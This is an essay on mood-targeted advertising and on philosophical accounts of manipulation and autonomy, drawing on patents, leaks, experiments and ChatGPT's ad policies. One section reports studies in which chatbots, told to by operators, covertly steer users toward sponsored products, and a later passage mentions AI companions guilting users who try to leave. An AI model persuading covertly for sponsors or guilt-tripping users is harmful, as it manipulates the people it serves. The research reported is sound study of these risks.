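For years, companies have sold adverts based on the mood of a playlist or article, and some have used cameras to read the reactions of passengers and shoppers. There is much less public evidence that a company has timed an advert to one person's inferred mood, as in case C, and there appears to be none that doing so raises sales.

A patent shows only that a company has described an invention and wants exclusive rights to it, though news stories about mood-based selling often treat patents as products. A sales claim is stronger evidence of what a company wants to do, but advertising businesses have a reason to exaggerate. Documented deployment means that a system ran on real customers, whether or not it worked. Measuring its effect requires comparing those customers with similar people who weren't exposed to it.

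### Patents for listening to moods

Spotify received a patent in January 2021 for choosing music based on the sound of a person's voice and surroundings. The patent, Hulaud's *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (2021), describes a system that takes in speech and background noise and works out what the person said. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify's latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state* explains that the system then uses the processed sound to find something to play. Spotify claims the system can detect signals including emotional state, gender, age and accent, according to the digital rights group Access Now (2021).

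Access Now asked Spotify in April 2021 to abandon the technology. Spotify replied that it had never used it in any product and had no plans to. In May, Access Now and a coalition of more than 180 musicians and human rights groups asked Spotify to promise publicly never to use, license, sell or monetise it. They argued in Access Now's *Coalition Letter to Spotify* (2021) that Spotify could still profit if another company used the invention. Access Now reported that Spotify missed the coalition's 18 May deadline.

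Spotify's reply is believable, because companies patent many things they never build, sometimes only to stop rivals from building them. The patent is also about recommending music, so even a working version might not have been used to choose adverts. But the campaigners were right that a statement about current plans doesn't commit the company to anything later.

Amazon's patents are more openly commercial. One, granted in 2018, covers a voice assistant that infers a user's physical and emotional state. In its example, a woman coughs and sniffles while telling the device she is hungry, and the device suggests a recipe for chicken soup, then offers to order cough drops. Amazon later sold a wristband, the Halo, that analyzed wearers' tone of voice to tell them how they sounded to other people. It discontinued the Halo in 2023.

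### Adverts sold by mood

Streaming services and publishers have openly sold advertising targeted by mood, but mostly based on the mood of the content. Spotify lets advertisers choose the kinds of playlist their adverts appear in, including playlists made for a mood or an activity. In 2018 The New York Times began selling "perspective targeting", which places adverts beside articles that software predicts will make readers feel a particular way. The newspaper trained the software on readers' ratings of how articles made them feel.

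An advertiser who buys a place beside an inspiring article knows nothing about any one reader, so this is closer to buying a slot during a television comedy than to case C. Advertising on playlists comes closer to case C, because a listener who chooses a playlist of break-up songs at two in the morning gives a fairly strong clue about their mood.

The New York Times said that adverts did better beside articles that evoked strong emotions. But the newspaper did not assign readers to articles at random, and people who choose a moving story may have more time or different interests than people who skim the headlines. An advert can also "do better" by getting more clicks without selling anything.

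*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, a 2024 legal analysis, describes the targeting of moods, emotions and stress as prevalent in online advertising. Its sources for this are two marketing pages, one of them on Google's site for advertisers, so the evidence consists of sales claims. Its term "emotion analytics" can also mean measuring how viewers react to an advert, rather than choosing who sees it.

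### The leak about insecure teenagers

The best-known allegation concerns Facebook. On 1 May 2017, the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked company document about young users' feelings. *Facebook research targeted insecure youth, leaked documents show* (Pells, 2017) says Facebook could reportedly tell from these users' posts when they felt "defeated", "overwhelmed" or a "failure". *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (Cabulea, 2017) adds that the document drew on data from more than six million young people and suggested that Facebook meant to sell the data to advertising partners.

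Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets 'insecure' teens* (2017) reports that Facebook admitted the document existed and that someone had shared the research with an advertiser. But the company called the story misleading and said it had done the research to understand how people express themselves, not to target them when they were vulnerable. It conceded that the work had not followed its normal procedures.

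Both accounts could be largely true. Facebook's staff may have analysed teenagers' insecurities to impress an advertiser even if the company offered no tool for buying adverts by emotion. In 2025 a former Facebook executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, made a stronger allegation, testifying to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had told advertisers when teenagers felt worthless and that it could show a girl adverts for beauty products after she deleted a selfie. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony false. A former executive's sworn account is better evidence than a sales document, but neither shows how many adverts Facebook targeted this way or whether they sold anything.

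### Cameras in stations and shops

Companies have used emotion-reading cameras on real customers. In 2018 the operator of a São Paulo metro line installed advertising screens with cameras on its platform doors. The software estimated the age and gender of people looking at the screens and whether they seemed happy, dissatisfied, surprised or neutral. A consumer group sued, a court ordered the operator to turn the cameras off that year, and the operator lost the case in 2021. The Brazilian clothing chain Hering also used cameras in a São Paulo shop to gauge customers' reactions to its clothes, and the consumer authority fined it in 2020 for not telling them.

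Network Rail tested Amazon's image-recognition software at several large British stations. Documents published in 2024 showed that the software estimated passengers' age, gender and emotions, and that staff had considered using the results to increase advertising and retail revenue.

These companies did deploy the technology, but mostly to measure people's reactions. A company that counts smiles in front of a screen can learn which advert people like and show it more often, without choosing a different advert for each passenger. This use also suits software that is more accurate for crowds than for individuals.

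### Changing the mood of a news feed

Facebook has published one experiment in which it tried to change people's emotions. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that for one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the list of friends' posts that users see first. Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. In one group, each positive post had a chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed, and that chance ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the user. Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had a comparison group that lost a similar share of posts at random.

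People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Removing negative posts had the opposite effects.

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. If people's word use followed a bell curve, about 50.8% of those shown fewer positive posts would be less positive than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the experiment had no effect. Kramer and colleagues reply that at Facebook's size even a tiny effect changes hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Their arithmetic is correct and gives a platform reason to care about the effect, but it gives users no reason to think that the feed controls their mood.

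The experiment didn't track purchases, and it didn't measure mood directly either. Someone whose friends all sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact while feeling as cheerful as before. But people wrote about 3.3% fewer words when they saw fewer positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when they saw fewer negative ones. A company that earns money from activity therefore has a reason to keep emotional posts in the feed, particularly happy ones.

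Nobody asked the users for permission. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked or studied, decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal's editor, Verma (2014), responded to the criticism in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on consent, but he was still concerned that users may not have had a proper chance to give informed consent or opt out.

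### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known field experiment on psychological targeting and sales concerns personality, which is much more stable than mood. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) advertised a British beauty retailer to women on Facebook for a week. They guessed whether each woman was introverted or extraverted from a single page she had "liked", such as *Stargate*, which was a sign of introversion. The women saw an advert designed either for their own personality type or for the opposite type.

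The campaign reached 3.13 million people and led to 390 purchases. Matched adverts produced 238 purchases among 1.58 million people, or about 151 per million, while mismatched ones produced 152 among 1.55 million, or about 98 per million. Women who saw a matching advert were therefore 1.54 times as likely to buy, but this amounted to only 53 extra purchases per million people reached.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a 2018 letter to the same journal that this wasn't a properly randomised comparison. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target group, but Facebook's delivery algorithm selects who in that group sees the advert, giving priority to people it predicts will respond. If the algorithm showed the matched adverts to keener customers, those adverts would sell more even if the wording made no difference. Matz and colleagues replied that the algorithm was highly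 unlikely to explain their results.

The figures give some reason to take the objection seriously. In the beauty campaign, 0.33% of people clicked, whether the advert was matched or mismatched. But 4.6% of those who had clicked on a matched advert bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who had clicked on a mismatched one. Either the wording or the algorithm could have attracted people who were more likely to buy without increasing the share who clicked.

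Matz and colleagues' second campaign, for a crossword app, targeted people by openness, meaning how much they prefer novelty to convention. Among people low in openness, the matched advert reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926, whereas an even random split would have produced similar numbers. Of those who saw the matched advert, 0.96% installed the app, compared with 0.41% for the mismatched one. Matching made no significant difference among people high in openness, who installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched advert.

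In the third campaign, for a puzzle game, the researchers wrote a calmer advert for an audience they had identified as introverted. It led to 15% more installations per person reached than the company's usual advert. The new advert may simply have been better written, though the paper's appendix offers evidence against this. Together, the three campaigns make it plausible that matching adverts to personality helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

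### The experiment nobody has published

A test of mood targeting would need to avoid the same problem. A music service that flags some listening sessions as sad could randomly assign half of its users to hear the "treat yourself" advert during flagged sessions, and the other half to hear it equally often at random times. It would then count purchases and returns for a month among everyone in each half, including people who never heard the advert, so that the delivery algorithm couldn't affect the comparison.

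If purchases were as rare as they were for the mismatched beauty adverts, this would take about 32 million people, 16 million in each half, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. A large platform already has that many users, but university researchers can't easily recruit them.

A platform that ran the test would have little reason to publish the result, because success would invite regulation and failure would make the targeting harder to sell. The lack of published results therefore isn't good evidence that mood targeting fails. Without them, though, nobody outside these companies can say how much it increases sales, and anyone who quotes a figure should be able to point to a comparison like this one.

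### Adverts inside chatbots

People tell chatbots how they feel, so a chatbot company doesn't have to guess their mood from songs or faces. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans, and it has since expanded the test to other countries. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

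According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google shows adverts around and within its AI-written search summaries, while Anthropic says it will keep its chatbot, Claude, free of adverts.

OpenAI places labelled adverts below ChatGPT's answers and says that they don't influence the answers. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to adverts. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) reports that adverts based on past chats require consent from users in the EU. Without it, OpenAI can still use the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device.

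Mood isn't on any of these lists. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, prohibit adverts in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental distress, grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. If OpenAI follows this policy, a user who writes that they feel lonely won't see an advert beneath the reply. This is nearly the reverse of case C, because the company has to detect distress to keep adverts out of these conversations.

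The policy is OpenAI's account of its own rules, so it isn't evidence of what users see. The company relies mostly on automated checks and accepts that they will miss some adverts. A passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily block adverts. The rule covers only serious distress, so it doesn't protect someone who is bored, excited or slightly fed up.

Past chats are a bigger gap in the placement rule. The rule applies to the conversation in which the advert would appear, but OpenAI also uses earlier conversations to choose adverts. This leaves open whether a chat about loneliness on Monday can affect which advert appears beside a recipe on Tuesday. A system that learns from clicks could make that connection without labelling anyone as lonely.

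OpenAI's advertising rules are also changing quickly. In February, the company kept adverts away from conversations about health in general. By August, it accepted some adverts for health and financial products. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counted four changes to the rules since March. The November version still bans adverts for health products that prey on body image or distress.

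Other companies may also receive what users confide in chatbots. Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media services. Three sent parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. The study doesn't show that anyone uses this information to infer moods.

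### When the answer itself is the advert

A chatbot could also promote products in its answers. OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't do this, but models generally will if their operator asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues in which instructions gently encouraged 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price, and most did. The paper also reports that asking the model to put the options in a table is a simple defence.

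In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well chatbots persuade people to choose sponsored products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing by chance would pick one 20% of the time.

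| How people chose a book | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 27% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored options until the researchers told it to persuade. Only 22% of people in the basic persuasion group noticed any bias. The labels seem to have reduced sponsored choices very little, but this comparison is uncertain because the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Even without that problem, sampling error means the labels could have cut sponsored choices by as much as 12 percentage points.

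The participants weren't spending their own money, so Salvi and colleagues tested whether they valued their choice by offering them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups, so the chatbots changed which book people chose without making them value it more. When the researchers then revealed the trick, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group. Roughly one in seven of the people who had wanted the book no longer did, a drop that Salvi and colleagues call modest.

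None of the chatbots had instructions to read anyone's mood. They used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the emotional language influenced people's choices. People chose a sponsored book most often when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly.

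## What separates persuasion from manipulation?

Manipulation influences people without reasoning with them or forcing them, and philosophers disagree about how it does so. On one account, the influence has to be hidden. On the other four, it sidesteps a person's judgement, makes them feel things that don't fit the facts, comes from someone who takes no interest in their reasons, or puts them under pressure. The five accounts mostly agree on whether a button that shames customers is manipulative, but they disagree about slow music in a shop.

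In everyday use, the word "manipulation" covers many different tactics. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), lists ten that a man might use to change a woman's mind, including exaggerating, nagging, sulking, making her feel guilty and making her doubt her own judgement. Exaggeration works best unnoticed, but she has to notice sulking for it to work. Anyone defining manipulation has to find something all these tactics share or accept that they share nothing.

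### Influence that people can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

They argue that people can allow for influences they know about. A customer who realises that a salesman is flattering them can discount the flattery and still decide for their own reasons. If they don't notice the flattery, they can't discount it, and will feel "played" when they find out.

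This definition suits timed adverts well. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose adverts appear only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. The advert could be accurate and the psychiatrist good, but the reader cannot know why it appeared at that moment.

Guilt trips are the main counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are usually obvious. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, but her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds an online case about Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more adverts for baby products.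 She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision.

Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly use guilt or temptation have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. That may be true of some salesmen, but it doesn't fit Mike, who doesn't try to hide anything.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Under that definition, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman would have done the same to a more trusting buyer. The definition would also imply that governments could get rid of manipulation by teaching people to spot it, without restraining anyone who practises it.

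This objection is weaker than the one about guilt trips. We can condemn the salesman for attempted manipulation, just as we condemn a failed robber for attempted robbery. Klenk thinks Susser and colleagues have ruled out this answer, but they write that attempted covertness is central to manipulation and treat the target's unawareness as the mark of success.

In *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which many people say they know that interfaces and algorithms manipulate them, and conclude that manipulation doesn't have to be covert. But someone can know that shopping sites use tricks and still miss the one in front of them, so the surveys are weak evidence against the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

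### Influence that sidesteps reflection

Sunstein's definition of manipulation in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) doesn't require secrecy. An influence is manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate, and the further it falls short, the more manipulative it is. A subliminal message would be a clear case, while a calorie label usually isn't manipulative. Sunstein considers a fictional advert from the television series *Mad Men*, which sells a slide projector by making people nostalgic for childhood, to be only modestly manipulative.

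Many good choices involve hardly any reflection, though. People pick an ice cream because it looks nice, and the shop that put it in the window hasn't wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. The outfit tells the interviewer very little about what the candidate is like day to day, but few people would call it manipulation.

The word "sufficiently" allows a reply, because a mortgage calls for more thought than an ice cream. But we then have to decide how much thought each purchase deserves, which may depend on the shopper's budget. Sunstein also concedes in a footnote, crediting Barnhill, that some judgements are properly automatic, such as an immediate liking for a food. The definition doesn't settle whether changing such a liking with pictures or associations is manipulation. The same uncertainty often applies to background music.

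Ten years later, in *Manipulation*, Sunstein doubts that one definition can cover everything and promises two quite different ones. *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein's article summarising the book, describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from deliberating, perhaps by stirring their emotions or burying terms in fine print. That sounds closer to the hidden-influence view. But the article also counts needless barriers to cancelling a subscription, which customers can see, so Sunstein's "trickery" must cover more than deceit.

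Members of the public seem to worry about both secrecy and lost judgement. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports on focus groups in which 46 British adults discussed technology that reads emotions. Participants feared that social media, and toys that respond to a child's face and words, would secretly exploit people's weaknesses. They also feared that social media would damage people's ability to think rationally. In a follow-up survey of 2,068 people, large majorities were concerned about manipulation through both social media and such toys.

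### When is a feeling a mistake?

An appeal to emotion can't be wrong just because it is emotional, which is a problem for any account that contrasts manipulation with reason. A smoker who sees a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet may learn nothing new and still feel afraid, but the fear is fitting because smoking is dangerous. Moral arguments also use feelings, for example when one person asks another to imagine being treated the same way.

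One could define reason broadly enough that emotional appeals can count as rational persuasion. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, we would still have to decide which emotional appeals are manipulative.

Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. In his account, manipulators try to make someone fall short of these ideals. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello false beliefs, as well as suspicion and jealousy that nothing in Othello's marriage justifies.

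In Noggle's 1996 version, whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer thinks the feeling is fitting. A food company manipulates people if it frightens them about a rival's food without believing the food is poisonous, but someone who spreads the same fear out of a sincere but wrong belief has only made a mistake.

Mike is a difficult case for this version. He thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, so by his own standard he is giving her a fitting emotion and isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the feeling is really faulty, whatever the influencer believes. On their view, Mike manipulates Janice if the trip is safe enough that she has little to feel guilty about. The drawback of their view is that a well-meaning person can manipulate others through an honest mistake.

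Either version works for a notice that two seats remain on a flight. Some worry about missing out is fitting if the notice is true, but the worry rests on a false belief if plenty of seats are left. The case is harder if the notice is true but the page flashes red and plays an alarm, because the worry may then be out of proportion to the risk, and nobody has an exact measure of how much worry is fitting.

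Instrumental music is even harder to judge. A slow piano piece, unlike a stock notice, asserts nothing that could be true or false, and the mood it creates may not be about anything. Guilt can be unfitting because the person has done nothing wrong, but it is hard to say what would make calmness unfitting in a supermarket.

Music can still mislead people if they attach the feeling it produces to something else, as they seem to have done when pleasant music improved their opinion of the loudspeakers playing it. One puzzle case in Sunstein's book is a campaign advert that sets accurate but out-of-context quotations from an opponent to terrifying music. The music gives viewers no information about the opponent, but they may come away afraid of them. On Noggle's account, the campaign has manipulated the viewers if it doesn't think the opponent is dangerous. A shopper who slows down to a ballad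 and notices the biscuits hasn't made a comparable mistake.

### Pressure short of force

Nagging and sulking work by making refusal unpleasant. They don't seem to give anyone a false belief or an unfitting emotion, since it is reasonable to be irritated by a nagging friend.

In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced by the treatment but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that the patient can hardly resist.

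Pressure can't fully explain manipulation, because a secretly timed advert manipulates people without exerting any. Most philosophers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. But some pressure isn't manipulative. A shop that announces it will close in ten minutes hurries its customers just by telling them how long they have. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* makes the general point that the area between persuasion and coercion is vast and that not all of it is manipulation.

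Joel Rudinow suggested a narrower test in 1978, under which pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a weakness they believe will make the target unable to resist. This test excludes the closing announcement. It may also exclude most shaming buttons, since participants in the SusBench experiment avoided them 85% of the time.

One can combine the accounts and define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases but doesn't explain why we use the same word for both. Noggle tried to explain this in 2025 by arguing that both work through mistakes. Trickery causes a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure causes akrasia, acting against one's better judgement.

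Repeated requests to turn on notifications show a weakness in this explanation. A user who gives in while still thinking it a bad idea has acted against their better judgement. But another user may sensibly decide that getting a few notifications is better than being asked again. The app has nagged both users in the same way. If nagging the second user is also manipulative, manipulation doesn't always involve a mistake.

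### Taking no interest in the person's reasons

According to Klenk, people act manipulatively when they want someone to do, think or feel something and choose a method without caring whether it will reveal any reasons to do so. For example, a shop might test two wordings for the button that declines an offer and keep whichever one sells more. If nobody at the shop cared whether the wording helped customers judge the offer, the shop acted manipulatively, even if the offer is good.

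Klenk first called this "careless influence", but the name suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care. Klenk now calls it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*.

Klenk's definition of manipulation is very broad. Suppose the same shop also tests an honest table comparing its product with its rivals', finds that the table produces the most sales, and adopts it for that reason alone. Customers now see exactly what a scrupulous seller would have shown them, but the shop still meets the definition because it would have used the shaming button if that had sold more.

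The best reply is that the definition covers only the seller's conduct. Klenk says it doesn't explain what it is for a customer to be manipulated, so the shop can act manipulatively without leading anyone to a worse decision. Klenk also treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral term. Parents of small children often use what works instead of explaining, and Klenk suspects this is often permissible. Anyone who uses this definition to criticise a business must therefore also argue that the business's indifference is wrong.

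### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

The hidden-influence view requires an intention, and Noggle's 1996 version depends on what the influencer thinks is fitting. A program that picks whichever advert sells best may have no intentions or views about which emotions are fitting. It could still learn to play a particular advert to people in a low mood, as in the earlier example of sad listeners.

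If manipulation always requires intent, a program that learns from past sales which adverts to show never manipulates anyone, and a company could escape the charge by letting software discover its tactics. If manipulation requires nothing of the influencer, we need another way to exclude a sunny morning that puts people in the mood to spend. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on influence that isn't accidental. This would include a trained system, which shows an advert because similar adverts have sold things before, but not the sunny morning, which would have happened regardless of its effect on sales.

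Some philosophers look for a compromise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pepp and colleagues say technology can manipulate in a looser sense than people do, and Nyholm describes "manipulation-like" influence. These proposals help us name the influence, but they don't help us decide who should be held responsible for it.

Klenk's account applies more directly. If a system picks whatever is most likely to lead to a purchase, its choice doesn't depend on whether the action reveals a reason to buy. One may still object that only something that can care about reasons can be indifferent to them.

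That objection is much weaker when applied to the people who built the system. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by trying to get them to do something while being reckless about the means. A company that trains a system to maximise sales and never checks how the system does it fits that description. Farina, drawing on another of Klenk's papers, likewise argues that emotion-reading systems can manipulate people through negligence, without anyone intending it.

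The people who use a system can also be unaware of what it does. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI raises the risk of unwitting manipulation. For instance, a shop owner might ask a chatbot for an email to win back customers and send it without noticing that it tries to make them feel guilty.

Whether manipulation requires intent or only recklessness affects how we judge real AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the manipulative farewells in their audit. If intent is required, we can't say whether those companies manipulated anyone until we know what they intended. If recklessness is enough, a company that has seen the farewells and left them in place has little defence.

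### The five cases

None of these philosophers has judged the five test cases, so the table applies their definitions to the cases. It assumes that each business knows what effect its design has and chose the design for that effect.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Unfitting feelings | Indifference to reasons | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Slow music for everyone | Probably | Slightly, if at all | Probably not | Yes | No |
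| (B) Cheerful songs on request | No | No | No | Yes, taken literally | No |
| (C) Advert timed to inferred sadness | Yes | Probably | Depends what the seller believes | Yes | No |
| (D) Shaming refusal button | Yes, or an attempt | Yes, mildly | Yes | Yes | Yes, mildly |
| (E) Companion that makes a user feel guilty for leaving | Yes, or an attempt | Yes | Yes, unless the company thinks the guilt is fitting | Yes | Yes |

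The accounts agree most closely about D and E. In D, the sentence on the refusal button gives customers no information about the offer, and its designer presumably doesn't believe that everyone who declines dislikes saving money. The sentence also makes refusing a little embarrassing. In E, the company presumably doesn't believe that its chatbot will be lonely, so by its own standard it is making the user feel guilty for no reason.

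The same verdict is harder to reach on the hidden-influence view, because customers can read the button and users can read the reply. But they may not realise that someone chose the words to make them feel that way, in which case the strategy is hidden. If they do realise it, Susser and colleagues can call it a failed attempt at manipulation.

The accounts differ on Case C because the service didn't cause the sadness, which may be a fitting response to the listener's life. On Noggle's account, whether the advert is manipulative depends on what the seller expects the sadness to do. If the sadness makes chocolate look like a cure for loneliness, and the seller knows it isn't one, the seller is exploiting a mistake. An advert for a bereavement group, however, might simply reach someone who needs it. On the hidden-influence view, both adverts are manipulative if the service is exploiting a weakness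 in how sad people decide.

On Sunstein's account, whether C is manipulation depends partly on whether sad people think less carefully about what they buy. The mood experiments described earlier don't settle this, because they conflict on whether people correct for good moods or bad ones.

Only Klenk's definition counts B as manipulation. The service picks songs to make the listener feel better, without regard to whether they reveal any reason to feel better. Klenk could reply that this is harmless manipulation, or that the listener's own request supplied the reason. The first reply is consistent, but it means that knowing something is manipulation does very little to help us decide whether anyone should object to it.

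The widest disagreement is over A. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level so that people choose it. They call this plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias, but say its benefits might justify it. Slow music in a shop works similarly, but has no health benefit to justify it.

A shop can't avoid influencing its customers somehow, but it can avoid choosing a tempo to raise sales. The manager might defend the choice by saying that a shop has to sound like something, and that even silence affects people. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a good reply to this kind of defence. Passengers on a packed train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

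On the other side, Sunstein could say that buying groceries needs little reflection, so the music takes little of it away. Noggle could say that the manager has no reason to think calmness is a faulty way to feel. The disagreement over A is therefore about whether influencing people without their noticing is wrong in itself, or only when it leads them to think or feel something they shouldn't.

In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition of manipulation will capture every case and that influences resemble clear examples of it to different degrees. Relevant features include exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, concealing the influence and departing from what people expect in the situation. Case C has all three. Case A involves concealment and perhaps exploitation, but people expect music in shops. These differences explain why C seems worse than A, but not where acceptable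 influence ends.

### What if the shop puts up a sign?

Suppose the manager in case A hangs a sign at the entrance: "We play slow music because relaxed customers buy more." Susser and colleagues think that telling people they are the target of manipulation isn't enough to neutralise it. People would also have to know who is doing it, how and why. The sign gives customers all of this information, so the influence no longer looks hidden.

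But the music may work just as well on a shopper who has read the sign. They can't feel how their walking pace differs from the one they would have chosen in silence, or tell which things in their basket they would otherwise have left on the shelf.

This is a problem for the hidden-influence view. If the sign ends the manipulation, a shopper who read it hasn't been manipulated, but another who was looking at a phone might have been, even though the manager treated both the same way and both may have bought the same extra biscuits. If the influence still counts as hidden because nobody can detect it at work, then being open about the method isn't enough, and the fault seems to lie in how the music works rather than in secrecy.

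Defenders can reply that the sign gives people a choice they didn't have, because they can now wear headphones, stick to a list or shop elsewhere. Sunstein seems to agree that openness matters. In a chapter of *Manipulation* (2025) on nudges, which are designs that steer people while leaving them free to choose, he writes that a convincing ethical objection is less likely if the nudge is fully transparent and has a legitimate purpose. On Klenk's definition, though, the sign doesn't affect whether the music is manipulative, because the manager still picks the tempo for its effect on sales.

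A retailer could test how much the sign changes the music's effect on sales. It would randomly assign shops to play slow music with a sign, slow music without one, or the usual playlist, using enough shops to detect a small effect. If slow music raised sales only where there was no sign, that would suggest customers can correct for the influence once they know about it, as Susser and colleagues assume. If sales rose just as much with the sign, and customers had read it, the music would be influencing people who knew what the shop was doing.

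## When does emotional influence violate a person's autonomy?

Emotional influence probably violates a person's autonomy when it gives them a desire they would reject if they knew how they came to have it. By that test, a listener who asks for cheerful songs, as in case B, has little reason to complain, but someone who buys chocolate because a service timed an advert to their sadness, as in case C, probably has a legitimate complaint. Not every philosopher accepts the test. Some think adverts rarely violate anyone's autonomy, while others worry more about lifelong exposure to thousands of adverts than about any single one.

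Showing that an influence is manipulative isn't enough to show that it violates autonomy, because people sometimes want to be manipulated. Aylsworth (2020), in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, gives the example of Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist. She doesn't care how the hypnosis works. If the hypnotist succeeds by using an unconscious fear, the method bypasses her judgement, yet she arguably has more control over her life afterwards.

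### Whose desire is it?

Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and behavior control*, defends advertisers against the charge that they control people. Arrington imagines seeing a television advert for Grecian Formula 16, a product that hides grey hair, and suddenly wanting to be young again. The advert caused this desire, but a desire can come from outside and still be a person's own. As the economist Friedrich Hayek had pointed out, people also get their love of music and art from the culture around them.

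Arrington judges which desires are a person's own by using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires. Gerald Dworkin held a similar view. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but also wants to be rid of the urge, so the urge isn't truly theirs. A desire that someone is content to have is autonomous. Arrington thinks most desires that come from adverts pass this test, because people often buy the same product again "without regret or remorse".

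The lack of regret is the important part of that evidence, since a smoker who longs to quit also keeps buying cigarettes. But people may feel no regret only because they never found out how the advert influenced them.

Arrington also asks whether adverts make people choose irrationally or compulsively. Someone who buys a lipstick to feel adventurous isn't irrational if wearing it does make them feel that way. Buyers act compulsively only if they know a good reason not to buy something but buy it anyway, for example a sports car when they know their family will go hungry. Arrington concludes that adverts violate autonomy only occasionally, though the article has no data on how often.

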